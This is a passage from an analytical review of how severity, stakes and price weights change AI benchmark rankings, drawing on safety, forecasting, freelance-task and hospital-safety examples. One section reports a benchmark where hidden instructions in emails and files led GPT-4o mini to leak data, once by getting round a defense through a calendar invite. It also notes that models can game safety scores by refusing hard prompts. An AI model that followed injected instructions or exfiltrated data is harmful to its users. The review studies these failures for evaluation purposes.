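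Abhishek and colleagues write that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Their results for the whole models contain no such pair. If two models are within 10% of each other on average harm, their tail scores differ by at most 14%. The rankings are also almost the same:

| Model | Average harm | Rank | Worst 5% | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1 | 1.689 | 1 |
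| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 2 | 3.782 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3 | 3.499 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 4 | 3.868 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.589 | 5 | 3.895 | 5 |

The other six models rank in the same order on both measures. Only one of the 55 pairs of models is reversed, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.96. When Abhishek and colleagues resampled the prompts, 80% of pairs differed reliably in the tail, and most of the remaining pairs were neighbors in the ranking. The reversed pair are also neighbors, so their swap may well be noise.

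One reason for the agreement is that the average already emphasizes severe harm. SHARP uses the judges' scores to give each kind of harm a value h between 0 and 1, then converts each value to −log(1 − h) and adds up the results. A value of 0.9 becomes 2.3 and 0.99 becomes 4.6, so going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds as much as going from 0 to 0.9. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the worst 5% of answers account for more than half of all measured harm. A comparison with a plain count of harmful answers might show more reordering, but SHARP doesn't include one.

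A tail average also scores models on different prompts, because the worst 45 prompts for one model need not be the worst for another. That is reasonable for measuring how badly a model can fail, but it makes it harder to explain why one model beats another. A model can also improve its score by refusing difficult prompts, since SHARP does not penalize unhelpful answers. Two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored safest by a wide margin.

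### Severity scales for agents

Some benchmarks produce item weights by grading the severity of each scenario in advance. *CAPSafe* (2026), a test for robots and other embodied agents, sorts hazards into four degrees of severity by averaging two language models' ratings. People agreed with the order in 28 of 30 pairs of hazards. *MME-Safety* (2026), which tests models that read images as well as text, has GPT-4o rate the potential harm of each request from 0 to 10.

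Other scales grade the action itself. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) uses seven levels, from no harm (L0) to a chain of increasingly harmful actions (L6). The levels depend on whether the agent's action is reversible, whether it affects anyone besides the user and whether it gives someone else new access. Owiredu-Ashley tested four models in a simulated office where an attacker had hidden instructions in emails and files. The scale couldn't reorder the models, because only GPT-4o mini took any harmful actions without a defense in place.

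The scale is more informative about defenses. One of them, called spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. It lowered the attack success rate for GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40%, but Owiredu-Ashley found that the worst outcomes became more common:

| Worst action in the episode | No defense | Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|
| No harm (L0) | 15 | 19 |
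| Irreversible, affects only the user (L3) | 4 | 4 |
| Reaches another party (L4) | 30 | 24 |
| Gives someone else access (L5) | 0 | 1 |
| Escalating chain (L6) | 1 | 2 |

Whether spotlighting helps depends on the weights. It prevents six L4 episodes but adds one L5 and one L6. If each level is twice as bad as the one below, those changes cancel. With a steeper scale the defense does more harm than good, and with a flatter one it helps. But L5 and L6 episodes together rose from one to three out of 50, a difference that chance could easily produce.

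Severity grades can also be wrong at the top of the scale. Three language models that judged the same episodes agreed closely with a rule-based program overall, but all three graded every L6 chain as L4, because they detected the leak and missed the escalation. Steep weights would put the most emphasis on L6, the level these judges failed to recognize.

A second defense, which removed dangerous tools, cut the attack success rate from 40% to zero. In one of 55 episodes, however, GPT-4o mini reached the attacker by adding the attacker's address to a calendar invitation. The benchmark had checked only for an email. The severity scale caught the leak because it covered the effect of every action, which is an advantage even without weighting the levels.

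Severity labels need the same scrutiny as weights. In *AcademiClaw* (2026), a test in which students set tasks for six AI agents, Gemini had 217 "high-severity" violations and Qwen3.5 had 146. Most involved files outside the assigned workspace. Some of those could expose private data and others might be harmless, but all count equally as "high." Gemini also ranked below Qwen3.5 on the benchmark's ordinary score for staying inside the workspace (31.6 to 34.4, higher is better).

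Averaging severity over failures alone can mislead in another way, because it leaves out how often failures occur. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) weights violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 and reports their average severity separately from their frequency. Suppose one agent commits a single severe violation in 100 tasks and another commits 40 minor ones. Ranking them by average severity would favor the second agent, which scores 0.25 against 1. But the paper's measure of overall risk is severity multiplied by frequency, which is 0.10 for the second agent and 0.01 for the first, so the second agent does ten times as much expected harm.

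### Do models fail differently on severe items?

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) is a rare study that includes both severe and minor items in a single test. It tests a system that answers questions about building regulations, and gives a weight of 3 to questions that affect life safety, 2 to other compliance questions and 1 to general ones.

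Over 97 runs, weighting changed the error rate by about 4% of its value, although the weights could have changed it by about 17%. The weighted error rate was higher than the plain one in 71 runs and lower in 17, so models erred slightly more often on the life-safety questions. For 87 of the 95 runs with full records, the 95% interval for the difference included zero. For the other eight, the whole interval was above zero, and chance alone would produce two or three such runs. But the runs share the same questions, so a few hard life-safety questions could have produced the whole pattern.

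Even a real tilt of this kind would not change a ranking if every system shared it. To find out whether severity changes a ranking, evaluators would need to publish each model's results at each severity level and include enough severe items to tell the models apart.

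## Do capability rankings change when wrong answers cost marks or tasks carry prices?

Penalizing wrong answers has clearly changed the ranking of language models on a large test of factual knowledge. No result has yet shown that pricing tasks changes a ranking, though few results allow the comparison. Betting returns rank forecasting models quite differently from the Brier score, but much of that difference could be chance.

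### Confidence targets

Most capability benchmarks give one mark for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess then costs nothing, so a model does best by never admitting doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. They propose that evaluators put a confidence target t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 mark, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) marks. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

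p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A wrong answer costs 1 mark at a target of 0.5, 3 marks at 0.75 and 9 marks at 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but that belongs to a target of two thirds.) This is the net benefit formula that medical researchers use, with right answers in place of true positives and wrong answers in place of false alarms.

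Suppose model A is right on 60% of questions and wrong on 40%, while model B is right on 50%, wrong on 5% and declines to answer the rest. With no penalty, A leads by 10 points. With a penalty of k marks per wrong answer, A scores 60 − 40k and B scores 50 − 5k, so B moves ahead once k passes 10/35, or about 0.29. That corresponds to a target of about 0.22. B is therefore the better choice even for a user who is not very cautious and wants an answer whenever it has at least a 25% chance of being right.

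### Accuracy against a penalized score

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), produced for Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, applies a penalty of this kind to 6,000 factual questions. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty is 1 and the confidence target is 0.5. Partly right answers and refusals count as zero. The paper also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right, which amounts to a rate of guessing.

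The table shows four of the 36 models tested. The shares of wrong answers and the last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy, guessing rates and top score.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | −10 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 0 | 19 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 5 | 20 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | −6 | 5 |

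Claude 4.1 Opus was less accurate than GPT-5 and Grok 4 but had the best index of all 36 models. It passes GPT-5 when the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about 0.16, and Grok 4 at about 0.4. With 6,000 questions, the standard error of the gap between Claude and Grok is about 1.6 points on the index and about 0.9 points on accuracy, even if their results are unrelated. Both gaps are around three times their standard error, so the reversal is not a sampling accident.

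Haiku's ranking depends more on the size of the penalty. It answered less than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but still ranked above it on the index. GPT-5 moves ahead if the penalty falls below about 0.83 marks. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might deduct only half a mark for a wrong answer, because the current index is rather lenient on abstention. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth, though no real model came close to doing that. Even the one that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions. Halving the penalty would put GPT-5 back ahead of Haiku by 9 points and leave Claude 4.1 Opus only about 1 point ahead of Grok 4.

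Weighting the subjects would also have changed the leader. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science, so a hospital and a law firm would have picked different models.

### Newer models on the same test

Later versions of the leaderboard show the same pattern at the top, with a gap that varies a good deal:

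| Most accurate model | Its accuracy | Its index | Best index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) |

In the first row, from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 37% of all questions and came third on the index. The 13-point gap is far too large to be sampling error. In the second row, from a later Artificial Analysis ranking, the two models are only one point apart, so "tie" is a fairer description than "reversal".

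Models from late 2026 differ widely in how often they guess. In Artificial Analysis's newest results, Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate, at 79%, while Gemini 4 Argon guesses on only 4% of the questions it can't answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra is second to Fable in accuracy but guesses on 59% of such questions, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A model that is right on 75% of questions and guesses at Astra's rate would score about 60 on the index. A model that guesses at Argon's rate would get the same score with an accuracy of only 62%.

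Still, a penalty of 1 can't lower Fable 5.2's index as much as it lowered GPT-5's. A model that is right on 79% of questions can be wrong on at most 21%, so its index can't fall below 58. Argon would need an accuracy of about 60% to reach even that minimum. The most accurate models of 2025 could lose up to 61 points to wrong answers. As accuracy rises, a fixed penalty is less able to reorder the leaders, and an evaluator who cares about the remaining errors needs a steeper one. At a confidence target of 0.9, a model that is right on 79% of questions and wrong on 10% scores −11, which is lower than the 0 it would get by abstaining on every question.

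The guessing rate alone would be a poor way to rank models, because any model can reach zero by declining every question. In the newest results, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

Comparing these results across penalties also requires caution because Jackson and colleagues tell each model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. A model tuned to answer at 30% confidence and one tuned to answer at 70% will swap ranks as the penalty changes, even if they know exactly the same facts. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence target. A single model could then be the best at every target, because it could answer freely at 20% and hold back at 90%.

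Whether models can do this depends partly on training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for training models to adjust their behavior to the stated target, after an earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, failed to produce distinct behavior at different targets. If such training becomes common, evaluators will need to run the test at several targets, because recalculating the score from one set of answers, as in the table above, would underrate any model that would have declined to answer if told the penalty for an error.

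### Tasks with prices

A price is a convenient item weight because someone has already paid it. *SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects over 1,400 freelance software tasks worth $1 million in total, from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. In a ranking by dollars, that feature counts as much as 640 of the $50 fixes.

The three main models in SWE-Lancer ranked in the same order by tasks completed and by dollars earned. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned about $403,000, o1 about $380,000 and GPT-4o about $304,000. But three models give only three pairs to compare, and all three date from 2024. The order of the top two is also fragile, because the $23,000 gap between them is less than the price of the most expensive task.

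The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as design and architecture. Its main metric is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. Each project counts equally, whatever the client paid. The best agent in 2025 met that standard on 2.5% of projects, or about six of 240. With so few successes, a ranking by dollars earned would have depended on whether one of those six projects happened to pay well.

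In results Anthropic published in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of projects, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%. To earn more than Fable, either of them would need its successful projects to be worth almost twice as much on average as Fable's. Freelance prices vary enough to make this possible, but it would be strange for a weaker agent to succeed mainly on the expensive jobs. Because Opus and Astra had similar success rates, their order could easily depend on prices.

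GDPval, a test of professional work that OpenAI introduced in 2025, uses economic data to choose which occupations to include but not to weight their scores. It covers 44 occupations with large total wages, drawn from the sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experts compare each model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and the result is a win rate over tasks. The public set has five tasks for each occupation, so occupations count equally regardless of their total wages. Weighting them by wages could change the order of two models.

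Prices are an imperfect measure of stakes because they mostly reflect how long the work takes and how scarce the skill is. For example, a $50 fix to a payment page can prevent a larger loss than a $5,000 redesign.

In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are nearly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Epoch changed the tasks rather than their weights, and the difference is bigger than most of the reweightings in this section produce. If a benchmark contains nothing like the work a user needs, reweighting its items can't make up for that. One organization's work is a narrow sample, though, so the gap may not carry over to a law firm or a factory.

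### How ForecastBench weights its questions

Designers of forecasting leaderboards have to decide how to combine very different questions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses two types. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and cover events such as elections. Dataset questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by 10%, come from templates applied to regularly updated data. The overall score gives equal weight to the average score on each type, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

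This choice matters because a dataset question asks for eight forecasts, from a week to ten years ahead, while a market question asks for one. If every forecast counted equally, the dataset questions would far outweigh the market questions. Sampling also weights questions unequally. Karger and colleagues draw equally from each source, but at launch one platform supplied 18 questions and a database of armed conflicts supplied 3,220, so any single question from the platform was much more likely to be in the test.

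The Brier Index, the leaderboard's headline number since March 2026, leaves the order unchanged but changes how large the gaps look. When Kučinskas and colleagues switched to it, their projected date for the best models to match superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) moved from March to May 2027, even though the forecasts were the same. To preserve the order, the index's square root must be taken after averaging the Brier scores. Suppose one forecaster has Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.16 on the two types of question and another has 0.096 on both. The second has the better (lower) average, but averaging their two indexes would put the first ahead, 70% to 69%.

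In April 2026 the superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index, and Good Judgment reports that they also led on dataset questions. No split between the two question types would therefore change who leads the main leaderboard.

The split does matter for newer models, which first appear on a preliminary board that contains only dataset questions. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that board, and news outlets reported that AI had caught up. By mid-April, only one of the four still ranked above them. Good Judgment has an interest in this argument because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but its point about the weights is sound because the preliminary board gives market questions a weight of zero. The comparison with humans is indirect on either board, because the superforecasters answered their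 questions in 2024 and the newer models answered different ones. ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty to make the results more comparable.

### Do the best forecasters make the most money?

Prophet Arena is a sharper test of stakes because it scores the same forecasts by both Brier score and betting return. Yang and colleagues use an example to show why the two measures can disagree. An event has a 60% chance of happening, and the market price is 50 cents. One model forecasts 45% and another forecasts 90%. The first has the better expected Brier score, 0.26 against 0.33, but it bets on "no" and loses an average of 10 cents per contract. The second is far too confident, but its forecast is above the market price, as is the true probability, so it bets on "yes" and gains an average of 10 cents per contract.

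In the full results for 23 models, the rankings by return and by Brier score are almost unrelated. Of the 253 pairs of models, 114 change order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.10. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first on return and ninth on Brier score, while GPT-4o ranked second and fifteenth.

Much of this is probably noise. A one-dollar bet on a long shot usually returns nothing and occasionally returns $20, so a few lucky bets can raise a model's average return. The five models with the best returns are all among the seven with the widest confidence intervals. If the models' errors were independent, sampling error alone would account for roughly two thirds of the variance in their returns. None of the 23 models made a profit, and the best one got back 98 cents for each dollar bet.

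Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, blame part of the mismatch on the size of the bets. Prophet Arena stakes the same amount on every market, whether the model disagrees with the price by 1 point or by 40. They instead make the bet proportional to the disagreement. If p is the forecast, q the price and y the outcome, buying 2(p − q) contracts earns

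2(p − q)(y − q) = (q − y)² − (p − y)² + (p − q)².

The first two terms are the market's Brier score minus the model's, and the last term is never negative. So a model with a better Brier score than the market is certain to profit over the same questions, before trading costs. A model with a worse score can also profit if it disagrees with the market often enough and is usually on the right side.

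They tried this on 18 combinations of models and prompts, including several models from 2026. Because these covered different events, the fair comparison is each one's Brier score relative to the market's. Their published figures also allow the return from equal bets to be worked out:

| Betting rule | Pairs in a different order from the Brier ranking | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Equal bets | 38 of 153 | 0.50 |
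| Bets proportional to disagreement | 23 of 153 | 0.69 |

With proportional bets, the five forecasters that beat the market on the Brier score also had the five highest returns, from 26% to 39%. Below them, the two rankings matched less closely. One version of Qwen 3.5 had the worst Brier score relative to the market but the ninth-best return, because its forecasts differed so much from the market's. With equal bets, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the second-highest return, though it ranked twelfth on the Brier score.

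These swaps are not firmly established either. Most of the 95% intervals for returns with proportional bets extend between 5 and 15 points in each direction, and Qwen's includes a loss. The simulations also leave out how large bets move prices. The values of tau are higher than on the original Prophet Arena data, but this can't be attributed to the betting rule alone because the models and events also differ. The two rows of the table, however, use the same forecasts and differ only in how the money is spread, so on those forecasts the way a user turns probabilities into bets changed the ranking noticeably.

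### Weighting questions by importance

A betting return gives more weight to questions on which a model disagrees with the market. That is useful to a trader, but the weights don't reflect how much a question matters, so a mispriced question about a basketball game can count as much as one about a war.

Neither ForecastBench nor Prophet Arena weights questions by importance. The closest evidence comes from changing the mix of topics. Yang and colleagues cut the share of sports questions from 76% to 50% and then to 25%, and their five main models kept the same order on the Brier score each time. The smallest of these tests had only 152 events, and some models with adjacent ranks had scores too close to distinguish.

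Another approach is to select questions for importance and then weight them equally. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions from news articles and company forecasts, aiming to cover consequential subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, ahead of GPT-5 (0.149) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.179), with a question about a hurricane counting as much as one about a sports result.

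If the 350 questions about international security, the Gaza war and Iran's nuclear program had ten times the weight of the others, they would make up 75% of the score, and the effective sample size would fall from 1,499 to about 600. The confidence intervals would become about 1.6 times as wide, assuming the questions are equally variable. That loss of precision is tolerable because a foreign ministry could use the resulting ranking.

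Models are harder to rank on rare catastrophes. Suppose a question with a weight of 100 asks whether a country will use a nuclear weapon this year, and one model says 1% while another says 3%. The first model gains 0.08 weighted points on the second if the country doesn't use one, and loses 3.9 if it does. Their order would then depend mostly on a single event that almost never occurs, and a leaderboard would need many such questions before the weighted scores were much evidence of skill.

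## How can stakes weights be chosen?

Evaluators can choose stakes weights by asking users, asking experts, borrowing a public scale or using market prices. None of these sources is neutral, and each leaves out some of the harm. The weight for a test item must also reflect both how much harm one failure does and how often the situation comes up in real use. A US hospital safety score combines both, and its history shows how much difference a new set of weights can make.

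### Asking users

Evaluators can ask users how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, which gives their decision threshold. Or they can ask how much people value each part of a composite score. *Medicare Beneficiaries’ Perspectives on the Quality of Hospital Care and Their Implications* estimates the effect of tying hospital incentives in Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, to what its beneficiaries value. Of 2,752 hospitals, 1,830 would receive less and 922 would receive more. Nearly $86 million would move between hospitals, about 0.1% of the payments they receive. Small hospitals in less populated areas would be more likely to receive less.

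However, a user's cost ratio reflects only that user's own stakes. When someone asks a chatbot for a weapons recipe, their cost ratio leaves out nearly all of the harm, because the victims are not users.

### Asking experts

Experts can consider harm to everyone. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds in late 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They then saw the other experts' answers and reasons and could revise their own. These five risks had the highest mean severity if organizations and governments add no new AI safeguards:

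| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The mean treats the steps between severity levels as equal, but the survey defined levels that are very unequally spaced. "Substantial" harm meant a financial loss of $1 million to $100 million, "severe" $100 million to $10 billion, and "catastrophic" more than $100 billion. If a catastrophe counts 100 times as much as severe harm, the expected harm from dangerous capabilities is 1.6 to 1.7 times that from false information, although their means differ by only 0.05. AI misalignment isn't among the top five by mean severity, but its chance of catastrophe, about 17%, is higher than that of false information.

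The definitions also put more than a million deaths on the same level as a loss of more than $100 billion. Taken literally, that values a life at $100,000, while US agencies typically use more than $10 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples on each level may not be equally bad. They also found that experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, which is where steep weights have the most effect. The experts rated the total harm from each kind of risk, so an evaluator can't use their ratings directly as the harm from one wrong answer.

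### Borrowing a scale or a price

Some public scales already give ratios. The Global Burden of Disease study gives each condition a disability weight, which rates the health loss it causes from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death). Someone testing a medical chatbot could multiply this weight by how long a wrong answer would leave a patient ill. But the scale covers only health, so it would give no weight to a leaked diagnosis that led to someone losing their job.

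The Cambridge Crime Harm Index weights each crime by the days in prison that English sentencing guidelines set as a starting point. These weights could help compare an AI agent's thefts with its frauds. But prison sentences reflect blame as well as harm, so attempted murder carries a long sentence even when nobody is injured, and an honest mistake that kills someone may carry none. Many AI failures are more like the honest mistake than the attempted murder.

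Market prices, such as those in SWE-Lancer, are easy to collect but undervalue harm to the poor. Suppose one error by an AI agent costs a person $500 out of savings of $2,000, and another costs an investor $5,000 out of $200,000. Dollar weights make the investor's loss ten times as bad. If losing 1% of one's remaining money hurts everyone equally, the $500 loss is about 11 times as bad as the $5,000 loss. Prices also leave out harm to third parties. A factory pays for control software based on the software's value to the factory, which may not include the neighbors' losses from a chemical leak.

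### How a hospital score moved to harm weights

Patient Safety Indicator 90 (PSI 90) combines the rates of several kinds of harm to hospital patients into one number. Since 2014, Medicare has used it, along with infection rates, to cut payments by 1% for the worst-scoring quarter of hospitals. PSI 90's original weights reflected only how often each event happened. *The problem with composite indicators* points out that pressure ulcers therefore counted 18 times as much as hip fractures after surgery.

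In *Incorporating harms into the weighting of the revised Agency for Healthcare Research*, Zrelak, Utter and colleagues (2022) describe how they added harm to the weights. They used Medicare claims to estimate how much more often patients with each event died, went to a nursing home or suffered other harms than similar patients without it. They multiplied each extra harm by a "disutility" between 0 and 1. Death counted as 1, a long nursing-home stay as 0.25 and each extra day in hospital as 0.0003. Some disutilities came from published studies. For the rest, eight physicians and three nurses ranked the harms, and a researcher converted the ranks into numbers by fitting a curve to the harms with published values. The team then changed several that seemed too high. They multiplied the resulting harm per event by the number of events.

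The table shows how harm weighting affected the weights of six of the events. Both columns of weights use the same new event definitions.

| Event | Harm per event | Weight by frequency | Weight by frequency and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure | 0.222 | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| Sepsis | 0.310 | 12.0% | 21.6% |
| Blood clots | 0.156 | 23.1% | 20.9% |
| Bleeding | 0.057 | 25.7% | 8.5% |
| Pressure ulcers | 0.308 | 3.3% | 6.0% |
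| Accidental puncture | 0.147 | 0.8% | 0.7% |

Adding harm shifted about 21% of the total weight across all ten events. Accidental punctures made up 44% of an earlier version of the score, but a narrower definition accounts for almost all of the drop in their share since then.

Deaths account for most of the harm. For respiratory failure, extra deaths contribute 0.186 of the 0.222 total, so the clinicians' rankings of lesser harms hardly matter. It matters much more whether respiratory failure caused those deaths or mostly occurred in patients who were already sicker. Zrelak and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses and similar factors, but they acknowledge that some bias from such differences may remain.

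### What happened to the hospitals' rankings

Chen, Rosen and colleagues (2016) scored 132 Veterans Health Administration hospitals with both the old and the harm-based weights, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.67. If the scores are normally distributed, about 27% of pairs of hospitals would change order. Only 5% of hospitals moved to a different category in public reports, probably because those categories are broad, but 15% would have faced different financial penalties.

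Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement matters*, applied four years of Medicare's penalty rules to the same data from 1,704 hospitals. Under the 2015 and 2016 rules, 95% of the penalized hospitals were the same. The overlap was only 40% between the 2016 and 2017 rules, and 46% between the 2017 rules and the 2018 rules, which introduced the harm weights. Choosing hospitals at random would have given an overlap of 25%. Only about 15% of penalized hospitals would have paid under all four sets of rules.

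Harm weights can't explain all of the change in 2018, because Medicare also added three kinds of events and changed how it standardized the scores. The 2017 rules reshuffled the hospitals just as much while PSI 90 still used frequencies, which Medicare had recalculated from its own patients instead of all patients. (Medicare changed the infection measures that year too.)

The weights still change with event frequencies. AHRQ's *Patient Safety Indicator 90 (PSI 90) Patient Safety and Adverse Events Composite* (2025) combines event counts from 2020–2022 with harm estimates still based on claims from 2012–2013. Pressure ulcers now have the largest weight, 21.9%, because they make up a larger share of the events.

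### What severity labels leave open

Labels such as "mild", "moderate" and "severe" give an order but no ratios. HALF's weights of 1:2:3 and NOHARM's of 1:8:24 both fit that order. Ten mild failures are worse than one severe failure under HALF's weights (10 against 3) but better under NOHARM's (10 against 24).

Knowing the order of severity is enough to compare agents only when one agent scores best under every set of weights that rises with severity. Otherwise, someone has to judge the ratios between the weights.

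Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, try to avoid that judgment. They argue that numerical severity scores for AI incidents are often arbitrary, since even curators of the same database rate the same incident differently. Their method uses only the order of severity to calculate how concentrated each type of harm is, and it ranks political and physical harms as the most urgent. When only the order is available, their measure is a linear transformation of the Criticality Index, an average rank used in cybersecurity. But an average rank implies distances between severity levels, usually equal ones, so the ratios are still there but less visible. Vei and colleagues report that the ranking of harms stayed much the same when they changed the order of severity. That is reassuring if people dispute the order, but it also suggests that severity had limited influence on the result.

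### Choosing weights for stability

NOHARM chose its weights partly because small adjustments to them had little effect on the ranking of models. This stability makes the leaderboard less open to dispute, but it isn't evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. The stability check uses only the models' scores, so a different group of models could lead to different weights for the same harms.

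How stable a ranking looks also depends on which weights the evaluator tries. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, tested whether eight models change their style when a user asks for their own opinion instead of the experts'. The weights in their score don't represent stakes, but they came from judgment in the same way. The score combines changes in first-person wording, in the share of sentences that take a stance and in overall meaning, with a bonus for consistent opinions. The last row below is calculated from their published results:

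| Weights on wording, stance and meaning | Kendall's tau with the published ranking | First place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 (published) | 1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Equal | 0.93 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.93 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.86 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| 0.24, 0.61, 0.15 | 0.79 | Gemma-3-27B |

The same four models stayed at the top under every combination of weights that Liu and Ren tried, and DeepSeek always came first. But all of those combinations gave meaning a weight of at least 0.20, and at 0.15 DeepSeek falls to third. Liu and Ren sensibly decline to name a winner, because the top three models' confidence intervals overlap.

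Zrelak and colleagues tested PSI 90 in a similar way. When they changed each disutility at random by up to 15%, more than 98% of hospitals stayed in the same quarter of the ranking. But a disutility based on 11 clinicians' rankings could easily be wrong by more than 15%.

If only the order of the systems matters, it can be enough that the order stays the same under a wide range of weights, as it did for the two agents compared earlier. But a company deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs to know how large the harms are.

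### Severe for whom?

The same answer can be harmless to one user and dangerous to another. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another language model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first without any information about the user and then with a user profile. Healthcare and finance professionals wrote the profiles to represent low, medium and high vulnerability.

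The answers averaged about 5, or "safe", without a profile. They scored 5 to 6 for low-vulnerability users and about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users. Adding as many as five personal details to the user's question didn't close the gap, whether Kempermann and colleagues chose details that users said they would share or details that professionals considered most relevant.

They did not check the ratings systematically against human judgments, and the judge may simply have marked answers down whenever the user was described as vulnerable. Scores also dropped for all three models, so the result doesn't show that their ranking would change. But it does mean that a question's severity depends on who is asking. If 10% of users are highly vulnerable and the answer scores 3 for them and 5 for everyone else, the average is 4.8, which still looks safe. An evaluator could instead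 test each question with several user profiles and weight failures for vulnerable users separately.

### When people disagree about the weights

Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, proposes combining the preferences of different groups by formula. People in each group choose between hypothetical evaluation results, for example a faster system and a more accurate one, and the evaluator infers how much they value each metric. This method, called conjoint analysis, comes from market research. The final weight on metric k is then

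w_k = Σ a_h w_hk / Σ a_h,

where w_hk is the weight group h gives the metric and a_h is the importance of the group. The proposal is purely theoretical.

People can then disagree about how much each group should count. In the earlier comparison of agent safety tests, Llama-3.1-8B overtook GPT-4.1-nano once AgentHarm had more than 57% of the weight. Suppose a company's customers would give AgentHarm 40% and its safety team 80%. If the two groups count equally, AgentHarm gets 60% and Llama ranks higher. If the customers count twice as much as the safety team, AgentHarm gets 53% and GPT-4.1-nano ranks higher.

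Waggoner also leaves open how to turn the inferred values into weights. His suggestions include linear, exponential and logistic rules. If a group's values for two metrics are 3 and 1, the linear rule weights the first metric 3 times as heavily as the second, the exponential rule 7.4 times and the logistic rule 1.3 times. The same survey can therefore produce very different leaderboards.

In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues instead try to give every large group of users a good option near the top of the ranking. They start from LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' answers and a formula turns the votes into one ranking. Suppose 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. LMArena's formula puts a, b and c at the top, so if users try only the top three, 40% of them see only their three least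 favorite models.

Their alternative aims for "local stability", which means that no more than a fraction 1/k of users should prefer any one excluded model to all of the top k. Here 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, which is more than one third, so f should replace one of them. The method's proven guarantee is much weaker. Even for choosing a single group of k models, the bound is roughly 16/k, which is over 100% of users for a top ten and therefore uninformative. Haghtalab and colleagues found that the method did much better than this bound in experiments based on LMArena data.

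The larger problem for stakes is that local stability depends on how many people are affected, not on how much each of them could lose. If the top three models pose a serious danger to 5% of users, those users are too few to change the list.

### One official number, or none?

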